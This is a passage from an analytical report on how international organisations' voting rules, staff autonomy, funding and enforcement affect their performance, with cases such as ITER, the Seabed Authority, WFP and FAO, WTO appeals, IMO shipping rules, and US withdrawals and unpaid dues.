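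The partners contribute mostly components rather than cash. This lets each spend its money at home and learn to make difficult parts, but the parts have to fit together. South Korea and Europe, for example, have both built sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel. Giving the whole job to one supplier might have been cheaper, but fewer partners would have gained the skills they joined to get.

In 2006 the partners expected to build ITER for about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. Later estimates exceeded €20 billion. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a schedule that would start research in 2034, delay fusion with the full fuel mixture until 2039, and add about €5 billion to the cost. Nobody knows the exact total, because the partners do not all publish what their components cost.

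Nobody had built such a machine before, and in 2022 engineers found faults in parts that had already arrived. These difficulties explain more of the project's problems than the voting rule does. Still, it is harder for a project to recover from mistakes when every partner can block the budget and no manager can easily replace a slow supplier.

ITER has kept rivals working together better than CERN has. Russia continued to deliver parts to ITER after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, while CERN, of which Russia was never a member, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024.

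### The International Seabed Authority: a veto for every interest

Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares minerals beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there and share out the benefits before states could start racing to claim the minerals.

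The Reagan administration refused to sign. It objected to limits on production, to rules that would have made companies share their technology, and to its lack of influence over decisions. In 1994 governments changed the deep-sea mining rules to meet most of these complaints. Every member of the Authority has a seat in its Assembly, but most power lies with a Council of 36 members that represents different interests:

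- four large consumers or importers of the minerals;
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
- four major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land;
- six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked states and islands;
- eighteen others, chosen to balance the regions.

The consumers, investors and exporters each form a "chamber", and the developing countries in the Council's other two groups form a fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus, most of its important decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block them. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 Council members support. The states with the most at stake can veto decisions as a group, but no single state has a veto.

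Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority because it did not get weighted voting, but that can be only part of the explanation. The 1994 changes reserved one of the consumers' Council seats for the world's largest economy if it joined, and the Clinton administration signed them. The Senate has never voted on joining, because some senators object to the loss of sovereignty and to paying royalties to an international body.

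The Council needs consensus, rather than a vote by chamber, to adopt the rules for commercial mining (the mining code) and to recommend how to share the proceeds. Members have negotiated over the code for more than a decade. In 2021 the island state of Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, used a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the code. The Council missed the 2023 deadline and still had not adopted a code when its session ended in July 2025. By then nearly forty governments wanted a ban or a pause, because scientists know little about the damage mining would do.

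In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up its own licensing for seabed mining under a 1980 American law. Within days, a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. The area included seabed that the Authority had already assigned to the firm's other subsidiaries for exploration. In January 2026 the American government also let companies apply for exploration and mining rights in a single procedure.

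China and many other members of the International Seabed Authority say that no state may license mining of the international seabed alone. The United States replies that it never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and may mine there as a freedom of the high seas. The Authority can put pressure on its own contractors and members, but it cannot stop an American company from mining under an American permit.

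Opponents of deep-sea mining may see the missing code as a success, because without it no company can do damage by mining through the Authority. But the delay also gave companies a reason to look elsewhere. With a finished code, The Metals Company would have had a legal way to mine through the Authority and less reason to apply in Washington.

### What each design bought and cost

| Design | What it bought | What it cost |
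|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan: international ownership, no veto on punishment | Wide support in the UN, but no agreement | Both great powers would have had to give up control of their most important weapon |
| Intelsat: votes by use, plus some allied support | A global system in five years | Allies accepted American control at first; the United States lost its majority later |
| CERN: equal votes, open results | Seventy years of joint research | Members cannot keep the results for themselves |
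| ITER: votes by contribution, unanimity on major matters | Rivals still work together | Long delays and a bill several times the original estimate |
| Seabed Authority: a veto for each chamber, consensus on mining rules | Nearly universal membership without the United States | No mining code, and a rival American licensing system |

Intelsat, CERN and ITER gave their members something they could not easily get alone. A state that left would lose its access or its share of the work, so members had a reason to stay even when they disliked a decision. The Baruch Plan and the Seabed Authority were mainly meant to stop states from doing something they could do themselves. The most capable state has the least to gain from joining such an arrangement, and if it can go ahead alone, the other states gain little from holding a majority of the votes.

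## Why do some organisations perform better than others?

Organisations tend to get better ratings when their staff can set priorities and run programmes without much interference from individual governments. Majority voting probably helps members take more decisions, but nobody has shown that it makes those decisions more useful. Treaties also seem to work better if members can punish each other for breaking them. These findings come from studies that compare dozens of bodies or treaties, so their measures are cruder than those in studies of a single organisation.

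### Who gets in the way, the staff or the governments?

Critics of international organisations have often blamed the staff. The economist Roland Vaubel argued that officials use their freedom to enlarge their budgets and influence. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves and take on tasks outside their mandate. If these critics are right, governments should keep tight control of the staff.

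Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), argues that governments are a bigger problem than an organisation's own officials. Governments want an organisation to serve a common purpose when they found it, but later their circumstances change and each is tempted to use it for national ends. Officials who want a bigger budget usually have to show good results, but a government may gain from a policy that makes the organisation fail. A grain-exporting country, for example, may not want a food agency to give poor countries food they would otherwise buy.

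Governments could try to prevent this by writing the staff's independence into the treaty, much as many countries have made their central banks independent. But nobody can easily force a powerful state to respect such a clause. Lall therefore expects policy autonomy to help only if the staff have it in practice, and he thinks two things protect it:

- Partners such as charities and companies can lobby governments on the organisation's behalf and bring in money.
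- Technical work is hard for governments to interfere with, because they struggle to write or challenge proposals they do not fully understand.

### How Lall tested the idea

Lall measured the performance of 53 international bodies using ratings that five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) published between 2008 and 2013. The British and Australian ratings covered results, costs and openness, among other things. He then surveyed the heads of all 53 bodies and combined their answers with data from the bodies' accounts to score each body's autonomy in practice.

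| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Do staff propose new policies? | 1 for yes |
| Do staff draft the annual budget? | 1 for yes |
| Do staff prepare the agenda for the governing bodies? | 1 for yes |
| How do members usually decide? | 1 for majority, 0.5 for supermajority, 0 for unanimity |
| How much of the contributions comes from outside governments? | 0 to 1 |
| How much of its income does the body earn itself? | 0 to 1 |

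Lall scored the same six points again using only each body's written rules. The two scores often differed, with a correlation of just 0.35.

He put the average donor rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and allowed for each body's age, number of staff and field offices. Each extra point of autonomy in practice went with a rating about 0.11 higher. The predicted rating is therefore about 0.33 higher for a body whose staff write the proposals, budget and agenda than for one where governments do all three. An extra point of autonomy on paper went with a rating only 0.02 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Bodies with strong partners or technical work had more autonomy in practice, as he expected.

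The five donors broadly agreed, and their ratings matched reasonably well with surveys that included people in developing countries. So the ratings probably reflect more than rich countries' preferences. But they are still opinions about performance and do not measure how much each organisation changed people's lives.

Governments may also give more autonomy to bodies that already perform well. Lall's data leave this possibility open because he ran his survey from late 2013 to early 2015, after the donors had published their ratings. To address this, he used only the part of autonomy that he could predict from how technical a body's work was, and the result held. But technical work might improve ratings in other ways, for instance by attracting skilled staff, and he accepts that the data cannot rule this out.

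The model explains less than a quarter of the variation in the average rating. More than three-quarters of the bodies work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, so the finding may not apply to an agency that inspects weapons. The finding also provides little evidence about voting in particular, because voting accounts for only one of the six points in the index.

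### Three food agencies in Rome

As the main example, Lall compares the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which gathers data and advises governments on farming, with the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid. Both have almost every state as a member and about 4,000 staff. Each has an executive board made up of about a quarter of its members, who serve for three years. But in the combined British and Australian ratings of fifty bodies, the WFP ranked eighth and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

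| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Written voting rule | Majority, or two-thirds on some matters | Consensus, with a majority vote in reserve |
| Practice | Almost always consensus | Usually consensus, but often a majority vote on sensitive matters |
| Who prepares the programme and budget | Committees of governments | Staff |
| Contributions from outside governments | 12 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Partners' spending compared with its own | 7 times | 82 times |
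| Administrative share of spending | About 20 per cent | 7 per cent |

The FAO's director-general formally proposes policy and drafts the budget, but governments took over most of this work. In 1946 food-producing countries, led by the United States, blocked a staff plan for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. In 1954 they obtained guidelines that barred food aid from replacing commercial imports. From 1980, rich countries that disliked the demands of the FAO's new members from developing countries delayed or withheld money.

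WFP staff resisted governments more successfully. During the Cold War they won approval for projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite opposition from the United States, the largest donor. In most of these cases the United States did not block consensus because it expected to lose a majority vote. This supports Payton's argument that governments bargain with the likely vote in mind. FAO members could also force a vote, but they hardly ever do, so the majority rule in the FAO's constitution makes little difference.

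Partners helped the WFP too. The United States had long wanted it to ship food from donor countries, which gave American farmers an outlet for their surpluses. Charities such as CARE and Save the Children lobbied for buying food nearer to the people who needed it, which is usually quicker and cheaper. American officials eventually changed their position, and the WFP came to buy more than three-quarters of its food locally or regionally.

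The comparison is imperfect because the two agencies do different jobs. The WFP can count the people it feeds, while the FAO is supposed to help end hunger, which depends mostly on what governments do. Lall notes that the number of undernourished people had barely changed in forty years, but the world's population grew by about four-fifths over that period, so the share going hungry fell a great deal. An agency that gives advice will also spend a larger share of its budget on offices than one that buys and moves four million tonnes of food a year.

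The WFP and the FAO both get most of their money from governments, so funding cannot explain much of the difference between them. Lall's explanation also depends partly on how he judges whether work is technical. He calls the WFP's work technical partly because more than half of its senior managers had graduate qualifications in engineering or business administration, while only one of the FAO's had a graduate qualification in agricultural science or public health. But business administration is not obviously harder for governments to understand than economics, so his argument about partners is more convincing.

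*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) extends the data to 54 bodies and adds a third food agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). It also puts less weight on qualifications and more on whether a task is hard for governments to monitor. IFAD lends for projects that help small farmers, so it earns interest and can relend repayments. By Lall's reasoning, this money should make IFAD harder for governments to control than the FAO. IFAD's voting system also differed when it began work in 1977, with rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries each holding a third of the votes. All three agencies are in Rome and work on food, but IFAD operates more like a development bank than like the FAO.

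### Four health bodies

The book makes a similar comparison in health. Besides the WHO, it covers UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV; Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries; and the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

| Body | Who has a vote |
|---|---|
| WHO | Every member state |
| UNAIDS | 22 states; UN agencies and charities sit on the board without a vote |
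| Gavi | Governments, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation, vaccine makers, charities and independent members |
| Global Fund | Ten donor seats and ten for recipient countries and charities; a decision needs two-thirds of each group |

Britain's 2011 review rated Gavi and the Global Fund very good value for money, and the WHO and UNAIDS only adequate. This fits Lall's argument fairly well. The WHO gets most of its money from voluntary contributions, which donors have mostly earmarked, so its staff have limited control over their programme. Governments in each region also elect their regional director, so the Director-General cannot choose or easily remove the people who run much of the organisation.

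Gavi and the Global Fund also have easier jobs in one respect. Lall cites Gavi's own estimate that it has helped to immunise more than 820 million children and prevented 14 million deaths. Vaccines work, and a body that buys them can measure its results. The WHO has to persuade governments to report outbreaks and run decent health systems, and it gets much of the blame when they don't. UNAIDS has the same difficulty, because it depends on other UN agencies to do most of the work. Charities have had seats on the UNAIDS board from the start, so giving outsiders a place on the board is not enough to earn a high rating.

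Gavi and the Global Fund are not intergovernmental organisations in the usual sense, because private members can vote. Lall's 2017 results did not change when he left out the public-private and non-governmental bodies in his data. These bodies were less independent of governments than they may seem, since governments provided 84 per cent of the contributions they received, on average.

### Does majority voting produce more decisions?

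Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, studied whether organisations keep taking decisions, rather than how donors rate them. They counted the decisions that the main governing bodies of 30 organisations adopted each year from 1980 to 2011. Because the European Union adopts hundreds a year and the International Whaling Commission perhaps a dozen, they compared each organisation with its own past. A score above 1 means that an organisation took more decisions that year than it used to.

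They then asked what happened when three features of the written rules changed: pooling, delegation, and access for outside groups such as charities, businesses and scientists.

- **Pooling** went with more decisions in the long run. Moving from a low level of pooling (0.12) to a fairly high one (0.37) raised the long-term score by about 0.14.
- **Delegation** went with fewer decisions. For the whaling commission in 1991, an increase from 0.08 to 0.25 would have meant four resolutions instead of six.
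- **Access** had no clear effect alone, but it helped where pooling was high.

Their long-term model gives a simple formula for the last result:

effect of greater access = −0.319 + 1.135 × pooling

Letting in more outsiders goes with fewer decisions when pooling is below about 0.28, and with more decisions when it is above that. One likely reason is that if every member has a veto, a single government can block whatever the outsiders propose, so consulting them takes time and achieves little.

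The finding about pooling is not very robust. It loses statistical significance if the model does not control for events that affected all organisations in the same year, or for lasting differences between organisations. Governments may also adopt majority voting because they already want to cooperate more. When the EU extended majority voting in 2009, its members had spent years planning closer cooperation, so output might have risen without the change.

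An organisation would also score higher on this measure for passing twenty empty resolutions than for passing one useful one. Sommerer and colleagues treat output only as a step towards solving problems, which is reasonable because a body that cannot decide anything will seldom achieve much.

### What other surveys found

Surveys can cover organisations that donors do not rate. *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) used a survey to compare 49 organisations on how well they solve problems and how legitimate their decisions seem. The ratings differed between organisations on both measures, but they reflect reputation, which may not match actual performance.

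Coen, Kreienkamp and colleagues (2022) surveyed specialists on climate change, development, finance, investment, migration, security and trade. They asked separately whether the people involved accept an organisation, whether states comply with its rules, and whether it achieves its goals. They also examined whether organisations with more formal authority influence governments more than looser arrangements. The main obstacles they found across the seven fields were political conflict, doubts about legitimacy and representation, and increasingly complex problems. Changing a voting rule would do little about political conflict or the growing complexity of the problems.

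### Do treaties work better with enforcement?

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues gathered 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and analysed the 82 better ones more closely. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, such as human rights and the environment, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve results.

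The title is stronger than the evidence supports, because Hoffman, Baral and colleagues counted studies rather than treaties, of which there are more than 250,000. If twenty researchers examine one human rights convention and nobody examines a successful fisheries agreement, the convention weighs heavily in the result and the fisheries agreement is left out.

Earlier work on human rights gives two more reasons for caution. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, a pattern that an average across all countries can hide. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss showed that monitors had become stricter, so a government that behaved just as it had in 1980 could get a worse score in 2010. After he corrected for this, joining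 the UN convention against torture was associated with more respect for human rights instead of less.

The finding about enforcement is plausible. A country that breaks a trade agreement hurts identifiable exporters abroad, and their governments can raise tariffs in return. A government that tortures its own citizens does not usually harm other states enough for them to do much about it. The Montreal Protocol, which has nearly eliminated the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined. Its success was also partly luck, because industry soon found affordable substitutes.

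But governments choose when to include enforcement. They may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, and the penalties would then get credit for results that would have happened anyway. If members do not want to keep a treaty, adding a tough penalty clause might lead them not to ratify it.

### How much do voting rules explain?

No study has compared the effects of voting rules, autonomy, partners, enforcement and task difficulty across the same organisations using a measure of real results, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributes. The evidence suggests that voting rules mostly affect whether an organisation can act, while other factors matter more for how well it acts.

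The WHO's campaigns against smallpox and malaria showed that performance can differ greatly under the same rules. The Security Council also took many more decisions in the 1990s than in the 1980s because relations between the great powers had improved, even though the veto had not changed.

The studies seem to conflict over how much freedom to give staff. Lall finds that autonomy helps, while Sommerer and colleagues find that delegation is associated with fewer decisions. They found little evidence that this is because staff with more power settle things themselves and leave less for governments to decide, since delegating final decisions made no clear difference. The number of decisions fell more clearly when states delegated agenda-setting or dispute settlement, perhaps because governments then spent more time watching the staff.

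A better explanation is that the two studies measure different things. Lall's result concerns what staff can do in practice, and his data show that this often differs from the written rules that Sommerer and colleagues use. A secretariat may also run good programmes while its plenary passes fewer resolutions, as the WFP can deliver food without many new decisions each year.

According to both studies, outside groups can help an organisation perform better. Lall thinks they need money and similar goals to do so, and Sommerer and colleagues find that they need voting rules that stop a single government from shutting them out.

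### Does autonomy make organisations less accountable?

Governments normally hold a secretariat to account by approving its budget, choosing its head and rejecting proposals they dislike. Autonomy weakens all three controls. Governments that cannot follow a technical proposal well enough to interfere with a good one will also find it hard to stop a bad one. Lall argues that interference usually does more damage than the mistakes governments would have caught.

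Staff can be answerable in other ways, such as publishing documents, submitting to independent evaluation and hearing complaints from people their projects have harmed. Lall argues in his book that organisations with such arrangements tend to be more effective. In his 2017 data, organisations with more autonomy in practice also tended to score higher on accountability and transparency. This does not show that autonomy makes staff more open, because donors like openness and good results and may reward both with more freedom.

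The World Bank's Inspection Panel is an awkward case for Lall, who usually warns against powerful members using their money to change an organisation. The Bank created the panel in 1993, after protests over a dam in India that would displace a very large number of people. It did so partly because members of the US Congress had threatened to hold back money for the Bank's poorest borrowers. People who think a Bank project has harmed them can ask the panel to investigate, so US financial pressure helped give poor people a way to complain.

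Control by governments also does not guarantee that an organisation is accountable to the people it is meant to help. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, the UN rejected the victims' compensation claims in 2013 and relied on its legal immunity. Its member states did not make it pay. The Secretary-General apologised only in 2016, six years after the outbreak began.

Staff autonomy can also protect weak members from strong ones. Vietnam had few allies among the WFP's donors in the Cold War and would probably have received less food if the largest donor had controlled the programme. But when a government joins a body with both majority voting and independent staff, other members can outvote it, and the staff can then carry out the decision in a way it dislikes. Such a government can reasonably ask for clear limits on what the staff may do, even if those limits make the organisation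 somewhat slower.

Funding from non-government partners creates a different problem. The Gates Foundation has been one of the WHO's largest contributors, and it has earmarked much of its money for polio. Lall's index counts non-government funding as a source of autonomy because it makes a body less dependent on its member states. But the staff may then have to please the foundation instead, and no government or voter can remove the people who run the foundation.

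## What happens when a powerful member refuses, stops paying or leaves?

Most organisations survive when a powerful member turns against them, but they may do much less afterwards. The member can block decisions, threaten other governments before a vote, withhold its dues or leave. A veto helps only with blocking, so the member can do the rest even in a body where every state has one vote.

### How often do organisations fail?

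Of 561 organisations founded since 1815, 218 (39 per cent) no longer exist, according to a count cited in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020). Those 218 lasted 23 years on average. In 101 cases a successor took over or the body merged with another, so the work often continued elsewhere. Closures peaked around the two world wars, and regional bodies closed far more often than global ones. Large organisations seldom close, although *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found 21 that had.

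An organisation can also stay open and achieve very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined economic organisations since 1950 and counted one as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52 per cent were alive, 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept an office open but made little progress. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, went eighteen years without a full meeting. Some organisations find other work. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper, and Gray treats change as a separate category in a later policy brief.

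Gray thinks that organisations stay active if they can attract good staff and let them make policy, which fits Lall's findings about autonomy. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample of 150 organisations, secretariat size was the only significant predictor of closure without a replacement, and organisations with more staff lasted longer. Treaty clauses meant to make an organisation flexible had no detectable effect. But governments give large staffs to organisations they already value, so hiring more people would not necessarily save one that its members no longer want.

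States rarely withdraw from international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no recent increase. Governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. Those that do leave tend to want different policies from the other members and to be losing power relative to them. About half eventually return.

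Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations and found that, on average, a member's withdrawal had no clear effect on whether the organisation closed. When a founding member announced that it was leaving, the risk of closure the next year was about five times as high, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 20 times. About 0.7 per cent of organisations close in a typical year, so five times the usual risk is still below 4 per cent.

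They also report that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, but the evidence for this is weak. The size of the estimate suggests that no organisation in the data closed in the year after a powerful member announced its withdrawal. However, there were only about 100 of these withdrawals, so we would expect fewer than one closure at the usual rate anyway. "Powerful" also included the three largest economies in any organisation, however small. We can therefore learn little from the data about what happens when the United States leaves a global body.

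### Blocking: the WTO's appeal judges

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the trade rules, a panel hears the case and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. This body is supposed to have seven judges, with three hearing each appeal. WTO members appoint judges by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 only one judge was left.

US administrations of both parties had complained that the judges missed deadlines, treated their own past rulings as binding and restricted duties on unfairly cheap imports more than members had agreed. Some other governments shared some of these complaints, but more than 130 have backed proposals to fill the vacancies. They cannot outvote the United States because the WTO's fallback power to decide by majority vote does not extend to the body that appoints the judges. Some trade lawyers have argued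 that members could find a way around this.

The founders of the WTO tried to stop losing governments from blocking rulings, as they could under GATT. A panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But if the loser appeals, the ruling has to wait until the appeal is over, and nobody can hear appeals now because the United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body. Any member can therefore in effect veto a ruling against it by appealing, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

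In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO rules already let two governments send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Members of the arrangement agree in advance to do this for appeals in disputes with each other, and three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal. The arbitrators gave their first ruling in December 2022, on Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

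The United States could not veto this arrangement because other governments did not need American consent to use it. But it covers only governments that choose to join. The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined, and a government that expects to ignore rulings has little reason to do so.

### Pressure before a vote: the shipping emissions rules

The United States has no veto at the International Maritime Organization. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

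The framework set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases a ship could emit per unit of energy it used. At first, a ship that exceeded only the stricter limit would pay $100 for each tonne of excess emissions. Emissions above the looser limit would cost $380 a tonne. The money would reward ships that used cleaner fuel and help poorer countries.

Formal adoption needed two-thirds of those voting. Members can object to an adopted rule, but other countries' ports could still apply it to their ships. Opting out would therefore not have protected American shipowners, so the United States had a strong reason to prevent the vote.

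Before the adoption meeting in October 2025, American officials threatened supporters of the framework with tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on individual officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed delaying the decision for a year. The proposal needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, which had voted for the draft in April, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus broke with the rest of the EU and abstained.

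It is hard to say how many governments changed their position because of the threats, since some were already worried about the cost of cleaner fuel. But a government could have given in while still thinking the framework was good. For a country that sells a lot to the United States, a new tariff could easily cost more than the shipping rules were worth.

By September 2026 support seemed to have recovered. Observers thought at least two-thirds of states backed central pricing and collection, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). That would be enough to adopt the framework if they all voted for it. But five more days of talks in November produced no agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that several delegations now argued that the treaty the IMO was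 amending did not allow compulsory payments.

On 4 December 2026 the members postponed the decision again. *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (World Resources Institute, 2026) blames a handful of countries for stopping a design that most supported. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue could make it harder to agree on the detailed guidelines and checks that the rules would need. His concern is reasonable because governments have to enforce IMO rules on their own ships and in their own ports, but the delay also rewards the governments that made the threats.

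Members have agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027 and could adopt that October. Gao reports that the first compliance period would start in 2030, two years later than first planned. According to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, the new text would probably mean a more gradual start and less money for vulnerable countries. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, has threatened to go to the international courts.

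### Withholding money: the UN's cash shortage

The United States must pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports that the UN collected a smaller share of its dues in 2025 than in any of the previous six years and ended the year with record regular-budget arrears of about $1.57 billion. It started 2026 with no cash reserves.

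In early July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned, "We don't have cash beyond August." The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) reported that only 119 of the 193 members had paid in full. The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, and China still owed around $430 million for the current year.

One of the UN's rules made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit members with any unspent part of its budget, even if the money was unspent because they had never paid it. If the budget was $100 million, and members paid $80 million and the UN spent all of it, the UN still had to credit them with the other $20 million against future dues. The General Assembly suspended the rule on 30 June 2026.

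Large payments in September kept the UN running. The United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, and China also paid, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Members still owed $1.46 billion in regular dues, over 90 per cent of it from one member, and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. The peacekeeping shortage had already forced the UN to send troops home.

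In response, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed cutting the UN's 2026 budget by 15 per cent, and the General Assembly settled on about 7 per cent. The UN eliminated about 2,900 posts on 1 January. Guterres has since asked for a further cut of $40.8 million in 2027 but warned that savings cannot make up for unpaid dues, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). Navarro makes the same objection. If a member that owes 22 per cent of the budget pays nothing, a 7 per cent budget cut reduces the missing amount by only 7 per cent.

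Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote if its arrears reach the amount of its dues for the previous two years. The United States owes over $4 billion, and its dues for the regular and peacekeeping budgets are roughly $2.1 billion a year at 2026 rates, so it must be fairly close to the limit. But losing its Assembly vote would not affect its Security Council veto.

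Members have also been reluctant to use this penalty on a great power. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed, and France was close to it for the same reason. The Assembly went almost the whole session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether the Soviet Union had lost its vote.

Withholding payments can also bring lasting concessions. In 1985 the US Congress ordered a cut in American payments unless the UN gave large contributors more say over the budget. The UN kept equal votes, but the next year the Assembly agreed that a key budget committee should work by consensus, which gave the United States much of what it wanted. In 2000, while the United States still owed large arrears, the Assembly cut the maximum share of the regular budget that any member pays from 25 to 22 per cent, again without changing the formal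 voting rule.

### Leaving: the WHO and the list of 66 bodies

President Trump first announced in 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, before the required year's notice had ended. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. When the country joined in 1948, Congress had made payment of dues a condition of leaving, but the United States left without paying about $260 million, and the WHO had no way to make it pay.

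The WHO had expected to spend $5.3 billion in 2026 and 2027 but cut its budget to $4.2 billion. The remaining members agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20 per cent. Members cannot earmark that money, but it does not replace everything the United States gave.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest in their 2026 policy brief that the American exit may have helped the other members agree on the Pandemic Agreement. The United States would probably have resisted parts of it. But the exit did not end the dispute between richer and poorer members that still holds up the agreement's main annex.

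In February 2025 Trump also ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). On 7 January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave 66 bodies. About half were part of the UN system, including some that do not have states as members, such as the UN University. The list included only a handful of the around 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs, mostly small ones such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

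The length of the list therefore exaggerates the extent of the US withdrawal, but some of the items matter, including the UN climate convention, under which governments negotiate limits on emissions. The United States did not announce that it would leave the UN or the World Bank, where it has vetoes and great influence.

A powerful state's departure can encourage other states to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. Most withdrawals do not lead to others, and governments that leave around the same time may share a complaint rather than be following one another.

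### Leaving to make others follow: from GATT to the WTO

The United States and the European Community used exit more successfully in the 1990s, when they wanted trade rules to cover patents and services as well as goods. Many developing countries objected, and GATT's amendment rules let them refuse the changes. In the 1970s, many of them had declined to sign optional agreements on subjects such as subsidies.

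Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) describes how the United States and the European Community moved from GATT to the WTO. The new trade agreements came as a single package, and a government had to accept nearly all of them to join the WTO. The United States and the European Community joined and then withdrew from GATT, so their old promises of low tariffs and equal treatment no longer applied to countries that stayed in GATT without joining the WTO.

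A country that exported shirts to the United States could join the WTO and accept its patent rules, or stay out and lose guaranteed access to the American market. Nearly all of GATT's 128 members joined. Each of these governments formally consented, without being outvoted.

In return, rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on clothing by 2005, and developing countries got extra time to introduce the patent rules. Some governments might have joined without the pressure, but the threat of losing access to the two largest markets left developing countries little room to bargain over the package.

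This worked because the United States and the European Community acted together and had a new organisation ready. When the United States left the WHO, it had no comparable partner and no replacement ready. Most governments stayed, because leaving would have lost them the WHO's help and gained them nothing new.

### What protects an organisation?

The best financial protection is to have several large funders, or income that does not depend on annual payments. The World Bank's main lending arm borrows on financial markets and earns interest on its loans, so a member cannot quickly cut off its funding. The Bank's arm for the poorest countries relies much more on donations, so a member can more easily put pressure on it by withholding money. The UN's regular budget depends on dues, so one late payment by a large member can leave it short of cash.

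Organisations are also safer if their members need a service they cannot easily get elsewhere. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, because those rules made posting small parcels from China unusually cheap. Leaving would have meant making separate postal arrangements with many countries. In 2019 the other members let it set its own rates for incoming parcels, and it stayed. The need for a postal system kept the organisation together, but also gave the other members a reason to make concessions.

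Notice periods give members time for such bargains. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, and a new government can cancel the withdrawal before the period ends, as Biden's did with the WHO. Notice helps less if the same government stays in power. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture body, for the third time on 31 December 2026.

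A veto may persuade a powerful state to stay, because leaving would mean losing it, but the state can still refuse to pay or cooperate. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League of Nations despite its unanimity rule. The League's membership fell from a peak of 58 to 23 by the time it dissolved in 1946.

A powerful state without a veto might be more likely to leave an organisation that can make binding decisions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no general link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals. Their 2024 paper cites one study that agrees and another that finds more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority. So it is unclear whether founders could keep members in by giving an organisation less authority.
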